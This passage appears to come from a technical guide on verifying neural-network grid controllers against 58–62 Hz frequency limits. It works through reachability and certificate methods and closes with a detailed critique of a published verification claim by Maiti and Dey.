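Zhou and Zhang (2021), in *Neuro-Reachability of Networked Microgrids*, did something similar for a group of connected microgrids. They had no equations for part of the system, so they trained a neural network to predict how that part behaves and combined it with physical equations for the rest. The network is part of the grid model, not a controller. Because it learned from limited examples, they added an error range, the smallest for which the reachable set enclosed all the recorded paths.

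Recordings can disprove a model's conformance but can't fully prove it, because the number of samples is finite and the next event may fall outside the set, as *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* acknowledges. This gap is serious for frequency limits because utilities record small deviations from 60 Hz all the time but rarely record frequencies near 58 Hz, where governors, motors and inverters may behave differently. A model that fits a year of ordinary recordings may still be wrong near the limits being checked.

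A detailed simulation can partly stand in for the real grid. By that test, Ajeyemi and colleagues' reduced model isn't conformant, because one simulated frequency left the set for 0.1 seconds. Adding an error term at the grid-following inverter would make it conformant with their 30 simulations. But the detailed simulation is also a model, so it would need to be compared with recordings.

Most grid studies use models that have not been shown to conform to the real system. Althoff lists several, including Mohapatra and colleagues' study of frequency controllers. The exception is a study of a power-station boiler, whose failure could shut down the whole plant. For that study, Elguindy had measurements from a plant in Munich. Comparable data for an entire grid is much harder to get because the grid has many owners.

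It may be possible to build and test the grid model in parts. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) cites recent results showing that conformant models of the parts can be combined into a conformant model of the whole. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) is about building models this way. Each plant owner could test a model of its own generator or inverter, and the grid operator could combine the models.

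Conformance compares the values reachable at each moment rather than whole paths, so to transfer a limit such as two seconds at 58.0 Hz, the engineer has to include the timer among the quantities compared. The safety check must also use the same reachability algorithm as the conformance test, or one that produces larger sets. Otherwise, the test's algorithm might enclose the recordings only because it overestimates the reachable sets, and a tighter algorithm in the safety check could leave some recordings out.

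The controller needs much less of this work. Its weights are known exactly, so apart from rounding errors and software faults, the network in the check is the same as the one in the inverter. The uncertain parts are the measurements it receives, the delay before its commands take effect, and the grid.

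## Testing for overlap and reading the verdict

Once the checker has a reachable set for every moment of the period, it needs only the lowest and highest frequency in each. If no set extends below 58 Hz or above 62 Hz, the controller is safe in the model. If one does, the controller may still be safe, because most methods compute sets that include some states the grid can't reach.

### Finding the lowest and highest frequency

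In a star set, frequency is a centre plus weighted coefficients, and the coefficients obey linear limits. The checker finds the lowest frequency by choosing the coefficients that make it as small as possible within those limits, which is a linear program. For the battery example after one step, where a sets the starting frequency and b sets the size of the loss, the problem is:

minimise −1.075 + 0.08a − 0.075b

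with a and b between −1 and 1

The minimum is −1.23, at a = −1 and b = 1, so the lowest frequency is 58.77 Hz. These coefficients correspond to a grid that starts at 58.8 Hz and loses 0.15 p.u. The maximum of the same expression is −0.92, so the highest frequency is 59.08 Hz.

This problem is easy to solve by hand because each coefficient goes to one end of its range. A solver is needed when ReLU splits or triangle relaxations add constraints that involve several coefficients at once.

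The whole test is a loop:

1. Take one set. If the network or a relay has split the reachable set into branches, each branch counts as a separate set.
2. Find its lowest frequency and compare it with 58 Hz.
3. Find its highest frequency and compare it with 62 Hz.
4. Repeat for every branch at every time step, and for the intervals between steps if frequency can dip there.

The verdict is "safe" only if every set passes both comparisons. A ten-second check of the battery has 21 sets, including the starting set, so it needs 42 linear programs. Ten generators, each with its own frequency, would need 420 if no set split.

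Passing the test is conclusive even when the computed sets are larger than the true reachable sets, because if the larger set doesn't touch the unsafe set, nothing inside it does either. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Johnson, 2018) states this as a lemma with a one-line proof.

With losses between 0.10 and 0.15 p.u., the battery passes when the checker keeps track of the link between frequency and command. Every set then lies between 58.75 and 59.2 Hz, so the verdict is safe, with a margin of 0.75 Hz above the 58 Hz limit.

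### A false alarm and a real violation

For the same controller, the sets that treat frequency and command as independent extend down to 57.74 Hz at 1.5 seconds, although the real worst case at that time is 58.75 Hz. The overlap with the unsafe set therefore consists entirely of states that the method added and the real system cannot reach then. The correct verdict is "unknown", because the check neither rules out a violation nor finds one.

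Now suppose the grid loses 0.25 p.u. and the loss stays there. The battery can supply at most 0.2 p.u., so it can't cover the shortfall. From 58.8 Hz, the model gives:

| Time | x | Frequency | Battery command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | −1.20 | 58.80 Hz | 0.14 p.u. |
| 0.5 s | −1.53 | 58.47 Hz | 0.20 p.u. |
| 1.0 s | −1.68 | 58.32 Hz | 0.20 p.u. |
| 1.5 s | −1.83 | 58.17 Hz | 0.20 p.u. |
| 2.0 s | −1.98 | 58.02 Hz | 0.20 p.u. |
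| 2.5 s | −2.13 | 57.87 Hz | 0.20 p.u. |

This is a counterexample, and the verdict is "unsafe". Frequency crosses 58 Hz about 0.07 seconds after the 2.0-second reading, but the test first detects this at the 2.5-second control step.

The full set of starting states also shows why every branch has to pass. After half a second, x is between −1.53 and −1.37. The second ReLU switches at −1.5, so the checker cuts the star there. States below the cut already get the battery's full output, and one step later their x is between −1.68 and −1.65. For the other states, x is then between −1.65 and about −1.60. At 2.5 seconds both branches are completely below 58 Hz, so every starting frequency from 58.8 to 59.2 Hz leads to a violation.

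Even a loose method can prove that the frequency becomes unsafe if a whole computed set lies inside the unsafe range. With the loss at 0.25 p.u., the sets that treat frequency and command as independent first overlap the unsafe range at 1.0 second. That overlap is a false alarm, because no real path is below 58.32 Hz at that time. But at 3.5 seconds the highest frequency in the set is 57.97 Hz, and since the real frequency must be in the set, it is below 58 Hz.

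### Confirming a candidate

Usually only part of a set overlaps the unsafe range. The coefficients in the solver's answer then specify a starting state and a loss for each step, which together form a candidate counterexample. The checker simulates this case with the actual network and the model's step equation. If frequency leaves the 58–62 Hz band, the verdict is "unsafe".

If simulating the candidate doesn't produce a violation, the verdict remains unknown. The candidate may have relied on a command that the network never gives, such as the negative battery command the triangle relaxation allowed. Another starting state could still cause a real violation, so the checker can run more simulations near the candidate or refine the sets.

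Simulations alone can't prove that a system is safe. In *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems*, Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018) give an example with two state variables and a small ReLU network with random weights. The system alternates between two sets of linear equations. It starts anywhere in a square around the origin and must avoid another square centred on (4, 4). The computed reachable sets do not touch the unsafe square in the first five steps, so the system is safe during those steps. Over ten steps they do touch it, and the researchers call the result uncertain, although none of their 400 simulated paths entered the square. Those paths started from points about 0.1 apart, and a path starting between two of them might still enter it.

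Xiang and colleagues' sets were too large because, at each step, they replaced the separate pieces of the exact reachable set with their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. They did this because the number of pieces grows quickly. The network's four hidden ReLUs alone can cut a flat region into as many as 11 pieces at each step, so ten steps could in principle produce about 26 billion. Taking the hull leaves one set per step but fills in the gaps between the pieces, so if the unsafe region overlaps the hull only in those gaps, the overlap is a false alarm.

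### Refining an inconclusive check

Splitting the starting set and checking each part separately helps the loose battery calculation only briefly. With four starting ranges, each 0.1 Hz wide, the lowest computed frequency at 1.5 seconds rises from 57.74 to 58.28 Hz, which passes. At 2 seconds it is 57.85 Hz, which fails. Even if the grid starts at exactly 58.8 Hz, the method fails at 2.5 seconds, because the uncertainty about the loss widens the set at every step.

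If the checker splits the set again at every step, so that no piece is wider than 0.1 Hz before the next calculation, the lowest frequency stays above 58.65 Hz indefinitely. This takes at most five pieces per step for one variable, but five pieces for each of the 22 state variables in Ajeyemi and colleagues' model of the New England grid would give about 2 × 10¹⁵ boxes. Star sets avoid the problem in the battery example without splitting, so it makes sense to restore lost links between variables before splitting the set.

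Shorter time steps help when the error comes from what happens between steps. In the earlier example with sets every 0.1 seconds, a lowest computed frequency of 58.02 Hz fails because the checker must allow 0.05 Hz for an unseen dip. With sets every 0.02 seconds, the allowance is 0.01 Hz, and 58.02 Hz passes. The engineer shortens only the checker's calculation step, because changing how often the controller acts would change the system being checked.

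Exact sets take the most computation, so tools usually use them only for the steps and branches where a looser method has failed. In Xiang and colleagues' example, a checker could keep the convex hulls for the first five steps and use finer sets only after that.

Some networks are hard for nearly every method to verify. The battery's command is the difference between two ReLUs that take the same frequency as input, which is why the looser methods wrongly allowed it to be negative. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built 46 test networks with many such pairs, and every property to be proved was true by construction. With ten minutes per problem, the two best of the five verifiers proved 36 of them. A controller with a limited output may well contain such pairs, so an "unknown" result is not strong evidence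 that the controller is unsafe.

### Soundness and completeness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and as complete if it reports every true property as true. Here, a sound verifier never returns "safe" for a controller that can let the frequency leave the 58–62 Hz band, and a complete one returns "safe" for every controller that always keeps it inside. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "safe" is complete.

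Soundness matters much more than completeness for protecting equipment, because a false "safe" verdict can put an unsafe controller on the grid. When the verifier fails to prove that a safe controller is safe, engineers lose time or reject a good controller.

Ladner and colleagues describe two simple entries in the 2026 verification competition that illustrate the difference. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation without splitting, and returns "unknown" if neither works. The method is sound in principle but incomplete, and it proved 544 properties, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982. SobolBox samples the network's outputs and searches for their extremes, and can report that a property holds when the extremes it finds are within the limits. Its developer calls these results high-confidence but unsound, because the search could miss a worse output. The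 organisers counted only two incorrect answers from SobolBox, but that record doesn't prove that its answer for another controller will be correct.

A network verifier labeled "complete" is usually complete only for a single pass through the network, given unlimited time and exact arithmetic. It can still time out, and a closed-loop check that uses it can still be incomplete if the grid calculation over-approximates.

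### What no checker can decide

If the period is unlimited, no algorithm can always finish and correctly decide whether a system with a ReLU controller can ever reach a given set of states. Schilling and Zimmermann prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that this problem is undecidable.

The proof uses a two-counter machine, a very simple computer that can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line of its program if a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will eventually stop. Schilling and Zimmermann build a network whose three inputs are the current line number and the two counters, and each control step carries out one instruction. The controlled system only returns the network's output as its next input, and the "unsafe" states are those in which the program has reached its stop line. A checker that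 could always decide whether such a system is safe could therefore decide whether any two-counter machine stops, which is impossible. The network needs only six hidden layers with whole-number weights, and the system has just one starting state, so simplifying the grid model won't remove the problem.

The theorem doesn't rule out a ten-second check. Schilling and Zimmermann show how to decide exactly whether a system that switches between several sets of linear equations can reach a violation within any fixed number of steps. Their systems have no disturbances, but the same conclusion holds for the battery example because its uncertain loss adds only one bounded variable per step. The calculation may still take far too long in practice. An algorithm that checks one step, then two, then three, and so on will eventually find any violation that exists, but it will run forever if there is none.

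The theorem still allows proofs for particular controllers, such as the earlier proof that the battery keeps frequency at or above 58.75 Hz for all time. It means only that any given method for finding such proofs will fail for some controllers.

### Rounding errors and solver tolerances

The definition of soundness assumes exact arithmetic, but verifiers compute with a limited number of digits. Linear-programming solvers also accept small violations of their conditions, often around one part in a million. These errors are too small to matter for the battery, which has a margin of 0.75 Hz, but they could change the verdict for a controller whose lowest frequency is 58.000001 Hz.

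Tolerances tend to cause false alarms because they let the solver consider points slightly outside the true set. The error can grow in a mixed-integer program, where a switch r turns each ReLU on or off through the condition h ≤ M × r. Suppose the solver accepts r = 0.00001 as zero and the engineer has set M carelessly high, at 10,000. Then h can be 0.1 when it should be 0. In the battery's second ReLU, that error makes the command 0.02 p.u. too low and the frequency 0.06 Hz too low after one step.

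Rounding is more dangerous, since it can move a computed minimum up past the limit and produce a false "safe" verdict. To prevent this, a tool can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, is designed to keep its bounds valid under rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. With other tools, an engineer can test against a slightly stricter limit, such as 58.001 Hz. The extra 0.001 Hz makes little difference, since a meter error of 0.02 Hz is 20 times larger.

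Until 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that broke a property's conditions by up to a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, this could make two opposite answers correct, because one tool could prove the original property while another found a violation of the relaxed version. The organisers now require the counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted set, and they run it through the network in a fixed software environment. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overrule another tool's proof. A grid engineer could reasonably copy this rule and label such cases "borderline" instead of "unsafe".

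Verifiers' error rates are difficult to measure because usually nobody knows the right answer. Troxell and colleagues therefore tested verifiers on 225 problems in which the property was mathematically guaranteed to hold. Several verifiers still reported violations, many because of numerical tolerances. In some of these problems the input range was 99.9% as wide as the largest range for which the property held.

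A separate set of problems with real violations exposed a bug that made one popular verifier return false proofs. The developers have since fixed the bug, which affected properties whose unsafe outputs satisfy one condition or another. The grid's unsafe set has exactly this form, because a frequency is unsafe if it is below 58 Hz or above 62 Hz. Checking the two halves separately would be an easy way to avoid similar bugs.

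The network in the inverter also rounds, possibly differently from the verifier. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision. The order of additions can also change a result. A proof about the network in exact arithmetic therefore doesn't automatically cover the deployed one, even if the verifier makes no rounding errors.

For a small controller, the engineer can treat the difference caused by rounding as another disturbance. If rounding changes each battery command by at most 0.0001 p.u., the lowest frequency falls from 58.75 to 58.7495 Hz. This bound on rounding has to hold for the actual processor and software. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which uses a set number of decimal or binary places, as a promising alternative because its rounding errors can be bounded. Checking the controller's code directly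 would address the problem more fully, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that earlier attempts to do this with software verifiers had mixed results.

### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can confirm an "unsafe" verdict by running the counterexample. The organisers of the 2026 competition counted 955 incorrect answers from a new tool, Agate, partly because a late bug made it produce invalid counterexamples. Rerunning them exposed the problem. A "safe" verdict has no counterexample to run, so its user has to trust the verifier or ask for a proof.

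For a linear program, the proof is a short list of multipliers. In the battery example after one step, the checker needs to show that x can't be below −2. It takes the limit a ≥ −1 and multiplies it by 0.08, then takes b ≤ 1 and multiplies it by −0.075, which reverses the inequality:

0.08a ≥ −0.08

−0.075b ≥ −0.075

Adding these to the centre, −1.075, gives x ≥ −1.23. That contradicts x < −2, so no point of the set lies below 58 Hz. Multipliers that produce a contradiction like this are called a Farkas certificate. A solver may need a long search to find them, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that checking time grows only in proportion to the size of the constraints and the numbers in them.

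Checking with exact fractions also eliminates rounding errors. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) does this so that nobody has to trust the solver. It also proves that a certificate for a problem with d variables never needs more than d + 1 conditions. The battery problem has two variables, and its certificate uses three conditions: the two limits and x < −2.

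When the verifier splits ReLUs, it has to prove each case separately. According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), the result is a proof tree that follows the verifier's splits, with a list of multipliers at the end of every branch. A million splits therefore produce a very large proof.

The program that checks the proof must be correct too, but it can be much simpler than the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues that directly proving a mature verifier correct would be nearly infeasible, and reports the first proof checker for neural networks that has itself been proved correct. The checker built into Marabou, an established verifier, has not been proved correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that it is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it has its own rounding errors. *TorchLean*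 (2026) goes further and moves network verification into Lean, a language where a small trusted core checks every proof. When it appeared in February 2026, its developers were still working on the full optimisation and splitting search that makes α,β-CROWN effective.

These certificates cover only the network, but a frequency verdict also depends on the grid calculation. If the grid model is linear, its step equations can be added to the list of conditions, as in the battery proof above. If the power-flow equations contain sines and cosines, the proof checker would also have to confirm the bound on the linearisation error at every step.

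## Examining the published 58 to 62 Hz check

Maiti and Dey, of the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur, trained neural networks to defend a grid against cyberattacks. They used NNV, a verification tool based on star sets, to check the networks against the 58 to 62 Hz band and reported no counterexamples. But the networks output commands for breakers and generators, and the paper contains no step that converts those commands into frequencies.

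### What the agent observes and commands

Maiti and Dey argue that attackers can exploit the fixed thresholds, delays and preset responses of conventional relays. Their agent uses the same protective actions but chooses their timing and extent. In their opening example, on the New England grid, an attacker falsifies power-flow measurements and the average frequency passes 60.5 Hz within a second. Conventional protection trips all generation at 2.5 seconds, and the frequency passes 62 Hz at 3 seconds. The agent instead trips 15% of generation at 1.1 seconds, and the frequency returns to the normal range.

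The comparison is a little odd. If all generation has tripped by 2.5 seconds, customers have no supply at 3 seconds, so it's hard to see how 62 Hz could damage their equipment.

The agent receives the frequency and electrical output of each generator, the power flow on each transmission line, and the breaker signals. It also receives two numbers from an anomaly detector on each generator. The first is the residue, which is the gap between the generator's measured and predicted output power, and the second is the threshold at which the detector raises an alarm. The detector predicts the power with an extended Kalman filter, a standard way to estimate the hidden state of a nonlinear system from measurements. Here the filter tracks 19 quantities, including rotor angle, magnetic fluxes and currents.

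The agent sends breaker signals, which disconnect customers or lines, and generator output settings, which it lowers to trip part of the generation.

### Training and simulated attacks

The training algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), uses two networks. The actor outputs commands, and the critic estimates the total future reward those commands will bring. Training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate. Only the actor runs after training.

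The reward has three terms. For each generator, the first is proportional to

1 − |f − 60| / 0.5

which is 1 at 60 Hz, 0 at 59.5 and 60.5 Hz, and −3 at 58 and 62 Hz. The second penalises line flows that differ from their normal values. The third should reward small residues, but the printed formula does the opposite. With r for the residue, Th for the alarm threshold and w for a positive weight, it is

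−w × (Th − 2 max(0, r − Th)) / Th

This equals −w when the residue is below the threshold and +w when it is twice the threshold, so the agent gets more reward for larger anomalies. The formula is probably a misprint, but anyone reproducing the agent from the paper would have to guess the right one.

Maiti and Dey trained an agent for each of three standard test grids, with 14, 37 and 39 nodes. Training took 500 episodes per grid. Each episode simulated 500 seconds in 50,000 steps of 0.01 seconds and took nine minutes to compute, for a total of 75 hours per grid. The simulated attackers manipulated customers' demand, falsified measurements or took over circuit breakers.

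In the hardware-in-the-loop tests, a real-time simulator ran the grid models while the trained network ran on a laptop, and the two exchanged data over Ethernet. The tests show that the network can respond in time over a real connection, but the grid was simulated.

Under attack, conventional protection let the average frequency leave the 58 to 62 Hz band on all three grids, while the agent kept it between 59.5 and 60.5 Hz. The agent sometimes disconnected many customers to do so. In one test on the 14-node grid, it ordered 30% load shedding at 0.3 and 0.6 seconds. In another, it ordered 25% at 0.4 and 0.7 seconds and tripped 5% of generation at 1.7 seconds. In both tests, the frequency under conventional protection had gone too high, and disconnecting customers normally raises frequency further. There may be a good reason for the agent's actions, such as an initial dip in frequency, but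 the paper doesn't give one.

### The formal check and its two results

After training, Maiti and Dey loaded the actor's weights into NNV. They describe the verification as computing every output the network can give for a star set of observations and testing those outputs for overlap with the unsafe set. It took 20 minutes.

The agent was trained to keep frequency between 59.5 and 60.5 Hz, and the check could produce counterexamples for that band. When the unsafe set was then defined as frequencies outside 58 to 62 Hz, the check produced none. The paper justifies the wider band by arguing that deviations within it do not significantly harm customers' equipment, and that the attackers' main goal is to damage this equipment.

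They attribute the counterexamples to the agent's "stochastic nature", but DDPG trains a deterministic actor. The algorithm varies its commands randomly during training, but the network in the check has fixed weights and always gives the same command for the same observations. Any real counterexample would therefore recur whenever the grid produced those observations.

The paper omits several details that readers need. It reports only one running time and one verdict for three agents, and it doesn't give the number of layers and neurons or the counterexamples themselves. It also doesn't specify whether NNV ran in exact or over-approximate mode. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the mode determines which verdicts the tool can return. In exact mode, it returns "safe" or "unsafe" and can construct the complete set of inputs that cause a violation. In over-approximate mode,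 it returns "safe" or "unknown", and after an "unknown" it runs random simulations to look for a counterexample.

### Commands compared with hertz

The definition of the check comes from Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*. For a network NN, an input set I and an unsafe set U, the check asks whether

Range(NN, I) ∩ U = ∅

where Range(NN, I) is the set of all outputs the network can give for inputs in I. In this definition U is a set of network outputs. For an aircraft network that outputs scores for possible turns, U might contain all outputs in which the wrong turn scores best.

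Maiti and Dey use the same formula, but their U is a set of frequencies, while Range(NN, I) contains breaker signals and generator settings. The two sets have no common units, so their overlap is undefined. For example, 0.15 p.u. of power cannot be compared with 58 Hz.

The reported results show that NNV did not simply compare the raw numbers with the band. A command of 0.15 is not between 58 and 62, so it would have counted as unsafe under both bands. Changing the band could have changed the verdict only if something produced values close to 60.

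The paper mentions only the network's weights and biases as inputs to NNV, and describes the analysis as running through the network's layers. The check may still have included a grid model that the paper leaves out. In 2020, NNV had a mode in which the user supplies equations for the physical system, and according to Ladner and colleagues it still supports such systems.

Alternatively, the frequencies may have come from simulation. Maiti and Dey write that no counterexamples could be generated because the agent "always maintained" frequency within the band, which sounds like a description of simulated runs. In that case, the check tested some cases but did not prove that the frequency stays within the band in all of them.

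If the check used no grid model, its "safe" verdict does not apply to frequency. The agent might still be safe, but showing that would require other evidence.

An experiment by Tran and colleagues shows how much a safety result can depend on the physical model. They checked a learned cruise controller much like the one in the 2026 competition. With a linear model of the cars, the controller was safe if the car ahead started at 27 to 30 metres per second and unsafe if it started at 24 to 27. When they added a small friction term and modelled the cars in continuous time, the same controller was unsafe at every speed they tried. Its weights had not changed, so analysing the network alone would have given the same result both times.

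Checking the network alone can still be useful if the limit is set on the agent's commands. For example, NNV could test whether the agent ever orders more than 30% load shedding, or whether it ever disconnects customers while every generator's frequency reading is above 60.5 Hz. The second property is well worth testing because of what the agent did on the 14-node grid.

### What a linking step would have to contain

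To determine whether the frequency stays between 58 and 62 Hz, the checker has to analyse the agent and the grid together as a closed loop. The battery example needed one equation for the grid, but this agent needs considerably more.

The first difficulty is converting DDPG's continuous outputs into breaker states, which are either open or closed. This requires a rule, such as opening the breaker when the output exceeds 0.5, but the paper doesn't give one. When a breaker's output could fall on either side of the threshold, the checker has to follow both cases, because the grid's equations differ between them. With ten such breakers, a single step can produce 1,024 configurations.

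The anomaly detectors are also part of the closed loop because the agent reads their residues. The New England grid has ten generators, so a model that used all 19 quantities for each would have 190 state variables, and the detectors would add another 190 estimates. Ajeyemi and colleagues' reduced model of the same grid has 22 state variables. Letting each residue take any value within a stated range would be simpler and still valid, but the sets would be larger because the model would ignore how the residue is related to the state of the grid.

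The model must also include the attacks. When an attacker falsifies a measurement, the agent reads one value while the grid has another, so the checker must track both. Maiti and Dey also assume that the agent can't control breakers the attacker has taken over, so the model must ignore the agent's commands to those breakers and allow each one to be open or closed.

If the agent acts every 0.01 seconds, as in training, a ten-second check needs 1,000 passes through the network. At 20 minutes per pass, that would take about two weeks, although later passes might be faster if the sets were smaller. An engineer could reasonably begin with the 14-node grid. Althoff's check of a 14-node grid with five generators, which did not include a neural network, took 207 seconds, so the grid part of the calculation looks feasible.

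### An input set that reaches 80 Hz

Maiti and Dey let the frequency in the input set go as high as 80 Hz because they assumed the worst attacks might push it that far. This range is sensible for a check of commands, since it covers how the network behaves in extreme conditions. But it creates a contradiction in a check of frequency, because a grid at 80 Hz is already in the unsafe set.

If the input set is also the set of starting states, the check must return "unsafe" at time zero, before the agent acts. Ignoring the first instant would not change the result. In Denholm and colleagues' example grid, frequency would take more than two seconds to fall from 80 to 62 Hz even if the agent tripped all generation at once, so the grid would be outside the band for that time whatever the network's weights were.

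So the reported verdict matches neither reading of the check. Comparing raw commands with the 58 to 62 Hz band would give "unsafe", and so would a correct closed-loop check from this input set.

What the authors may have wanted is a recovery property. It would allow the grid to start outside the band and require it to be inside from some time T₁ onwards:

R(t) ∩ U = ∅ for every t from T₁ to T

where R(t) is the set of states the grid can be in at time t. This is a reasonable thing to ask of an agent that responds to attacks. But someone has to choose T₁, and it matters a great deal, because generators in Texas may trip immediately at 61.8 Hz. A recovery that takes three seconds would come too late for them.

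The 80 Hz ceiling is also the only input limit in the paper. The paper gives no lower limit on frequency, so a reader can't tell whether the check covered severe power shortages. It gives no ranges for line flows, residues, alarm thresholds, breaker signals or generator output either. In a closed-loop check, the engineer would choose ranges only for the starting states and the attacks, and the calculation would determine what the network could observe at each later step.

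### The algorithm as printed

The algorithm of Bak and colleagues works through a queue of sets:

1. Put the input set in the queue.
2. Take a set out of the queue. If it is about to enter a new layer, apply that layer's weights.
3. If the set has passed through all the layers, test it against the unsafe set. If they overlap, stop and return "unsafe".
4. If it has layers left, process the next ReLU, splitting the set if the ReLU's input can have either sign. Put the results back in the queue.
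5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty, then return "safe".

Bak and colleagues print this as two listings. The first is the loop that empties the queue. The second is a function that moves one set past one ReLU and ends by returning "safe", which a comment explains as "safe so far". Maiti and Dey's Algorithm 1 combines the opening lines of the first listing with all of the second but leaves out the loop, so it never takes a set out of the queue.

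Followed literally, the printed algorithm applies the first layer's weights, processes one ReLU, queues the results and returns "safe" for any network and any unsafe set. Suppose the battery in the small network example must never supply more than 0.15 p.u. For frequencies between 58 and 60 Hz, the network breaks this limit whenever frequency is below 58.75 Hz. The printed algorithm splits the input set at 59.5 Hz, queues both halves and returns "safe" without checking any commands. The original algorithm would process both halves through the rest of the network, find commands of up to 0.2 p.u. and return "unsafe".

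This assumes that the layer counter starts at zero, as in the original. The opening line could also mean that the counter starts at the total number of layers. The algorithm would then treat the input set as the final output, find frequencies up to 80 Hz in it and return "unsafe". Either way, the answer doesn't depend on the network's weights.

Adding a loop around the printed lines would not be enough to repair the algorithm. When a set has passed through all the layers without touching the unsafe set, the algorithm returns "safe". In the original, this result goes back to the loop, which moves on to the next set. In a single listing, it ends the whole check, so the algorithm could return "safe" after one harmless branch without checking the others. For the battery, that branch could be the one above 59.5 Hz, where the command is always zero.

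The printed version also has a problem with ReLUs whose input is never negative. For these, the original has "do nothing", after which the set goes back into the queue. The printed version has "continue", which in most programming languages skips to the next round of a loop. The algorithm would then skip the line that returns the set to the queue, so it would never test the set.

None of this shows that the software gave a wrong answer. NNV has its own implementation of the search, and Maiti and Dey write in the text that the process repeats until the network's status is known. The listing is probably a faulty copy of a sound algorithm. But they published no other description of the run, so readers can't tell from the listing what the tool did.

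### Widening the band after a failed check

Changing the limit after a failure isn't necessarily wrong. Trying several thresholds until one works makes a false positive more likely in a statistical test, but not in a proof. If the agent keeps frequency between 58 and 62 Hz, that remains true however many narrower bands it failed first. Maiti and Dey also disclosed the first result, which many researchers might have left out.

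Their justification for the new limit is weak. They cite two papers for the band, both about attacks that use hijacked household devices to change demand. The frequency limits in those papers protect generators, not customers' equipment. They also trained the agent to keep frequency within half a hertz of 60 Hz, so a check against that band, not the wider one, would have shown whether training had succeeded.

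The abstract and conclusion also do not mention that the agent failed with its own target band. In the abstract, the agent's safety is "formally verified", and in the conclusion the verified agent "ensures reliable grid operation".

If the frequencies were valid, the two results would place the worst case between just over 0.5 Hz and almost 2 Hz away from 60 Hz. A deviation of just over 0.5 Hz would hardly matter, but one of almost 2 Hz could trigger all three stages of load shedding in Texas. To narrow this range, the authors could have tried 1.25 Hz either side of 60 Hz, then halved the remaining range after each result. Five runs of 20 minutes each would have located the limit to within 0.05 Hz in less than two hours.

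### What the simulations add

Without a valid proof about frequency, the case for the agent rests on the simulations, which are fairly extensive. On the New England grid, Maiti and Dey compared the agent with two defences from earlier research, each designed for one type of attack. Each defence worked against its own type but let frequency deviate by more than 2 Hz in other cases. The agent kept the deviation within 0.5 Hz in all four attack scenarios.

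They also tested the agent on ordinary accidents, with five transmission lines out of service and four transformers short-circuited. It did about as well as conventional protection. This is useful evidence, because an agent trained on attacks could easily have overreacted to a natural fault.

In another set of tests, the line parameters in the model were wrong by 2% to 10%. Frequency then sometimes deviated by more than 0.5 Hz, though always by less than 2 Hz. So fairly small modelling errors could push the frequency outside the band the agent was trained to maintain. The paper reports no similar tests with errors in inertia.

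All these results use the average frequency of the generators, so an individual generator could have left the band without showing up in the plots. The attack tests also used the same types of attack as the training. Maiti and Dey acknowledge that they trained the agent on only one attack at a time and that it might do worse against several at once. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the agent can mitigate any cyber-physical attack.

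A closed-loop proof could have filled much of this gap. If the model allowed false measurements and hijacked breakers at the same time, the reachable set would cover every combination within the stated bounds, even those that never occurred in training.

### Later work

As of December 2026, the study appears to have no later version, no public code and no published reply to criticism. The *Suman Maiti* page in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, was last updated in July 2025 and lists the study only as a 2024 preprint.

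Two months after that preprint, Maiti, Dey and three colleagues released *Learning-Enabled Adaptive Voltage Protection Against Load Alteration Attacks On Smart Grids* (2024), which describes an agent that adjusts the thresholds of voltage relays. The agent's guarantee comes from game theory. The researchers trained it against a second agent that plays the attacker, proved that their game has an equilibrium, and concluded that the defence mitigates any attack strategy of the kind they studied.

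To show that the defence works, the researchers would need to bound the damage that the best attack can do against the network they trained. The existence of an equilibrium is not enough. At an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, but the attacker's best result might still be a blackout. Training might also stop at a strategy that is not the equilibrium.

### Questions to ask about a verification claim

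- What are the units of the unsafe set, and does the checker compute a set in the same units?
- If the limit is on frequency, which grid model turns commands into frequency, and for how many seconds does the check run?
- What range did the engineers allow for each input, and are any of the starting states already unsafe?
- Which disturbances or attacks does the proof allow, and can they happen together?
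- Did anyone change the limit, the inputs or the network after a failed check, and what were the earlier counterexamples?
- Can someone else rerun the check from published weights, settings and code?
- Does the same check reject a controller that is known to be bad? An untrained network with random weights is an easy test. If it passes too, the verdict says little about the training.

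## What to do when the check does not return safe

After an "unknown" verdict, engineers should first run a finer calculation, since the controller may already be safe. After an "unsafe" verdict, they can restrict the conditions in which the controller runs, retrain it, repair the part that failed, or add a layer that overrides bad commands. None of these helps if the equipment is too weak to hold the frequency, so engineers should rule that out before they change the controller.

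### When no command is enough

In the earlier counterexample, the grid lost 0.25 p.u. of power, the battery could supply at most 0.2 p.u., and frequency fell from 58.8 to 58 Hz in about 2.07 seconds. Even the best possible network, ordering full power from the start, would have left the grid short by 0.05 p.u. Frequency would then have fallen by 0.3 Hz per second and reached 58 Hz after 2.67 seconds, only 0.6 seconds later.

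For a constant loss d and a maximum battery power u_max, frequency can stay above the lower limit for a time t only if

(f₀ / 2H) × (d − u_max) × t ≤ margin

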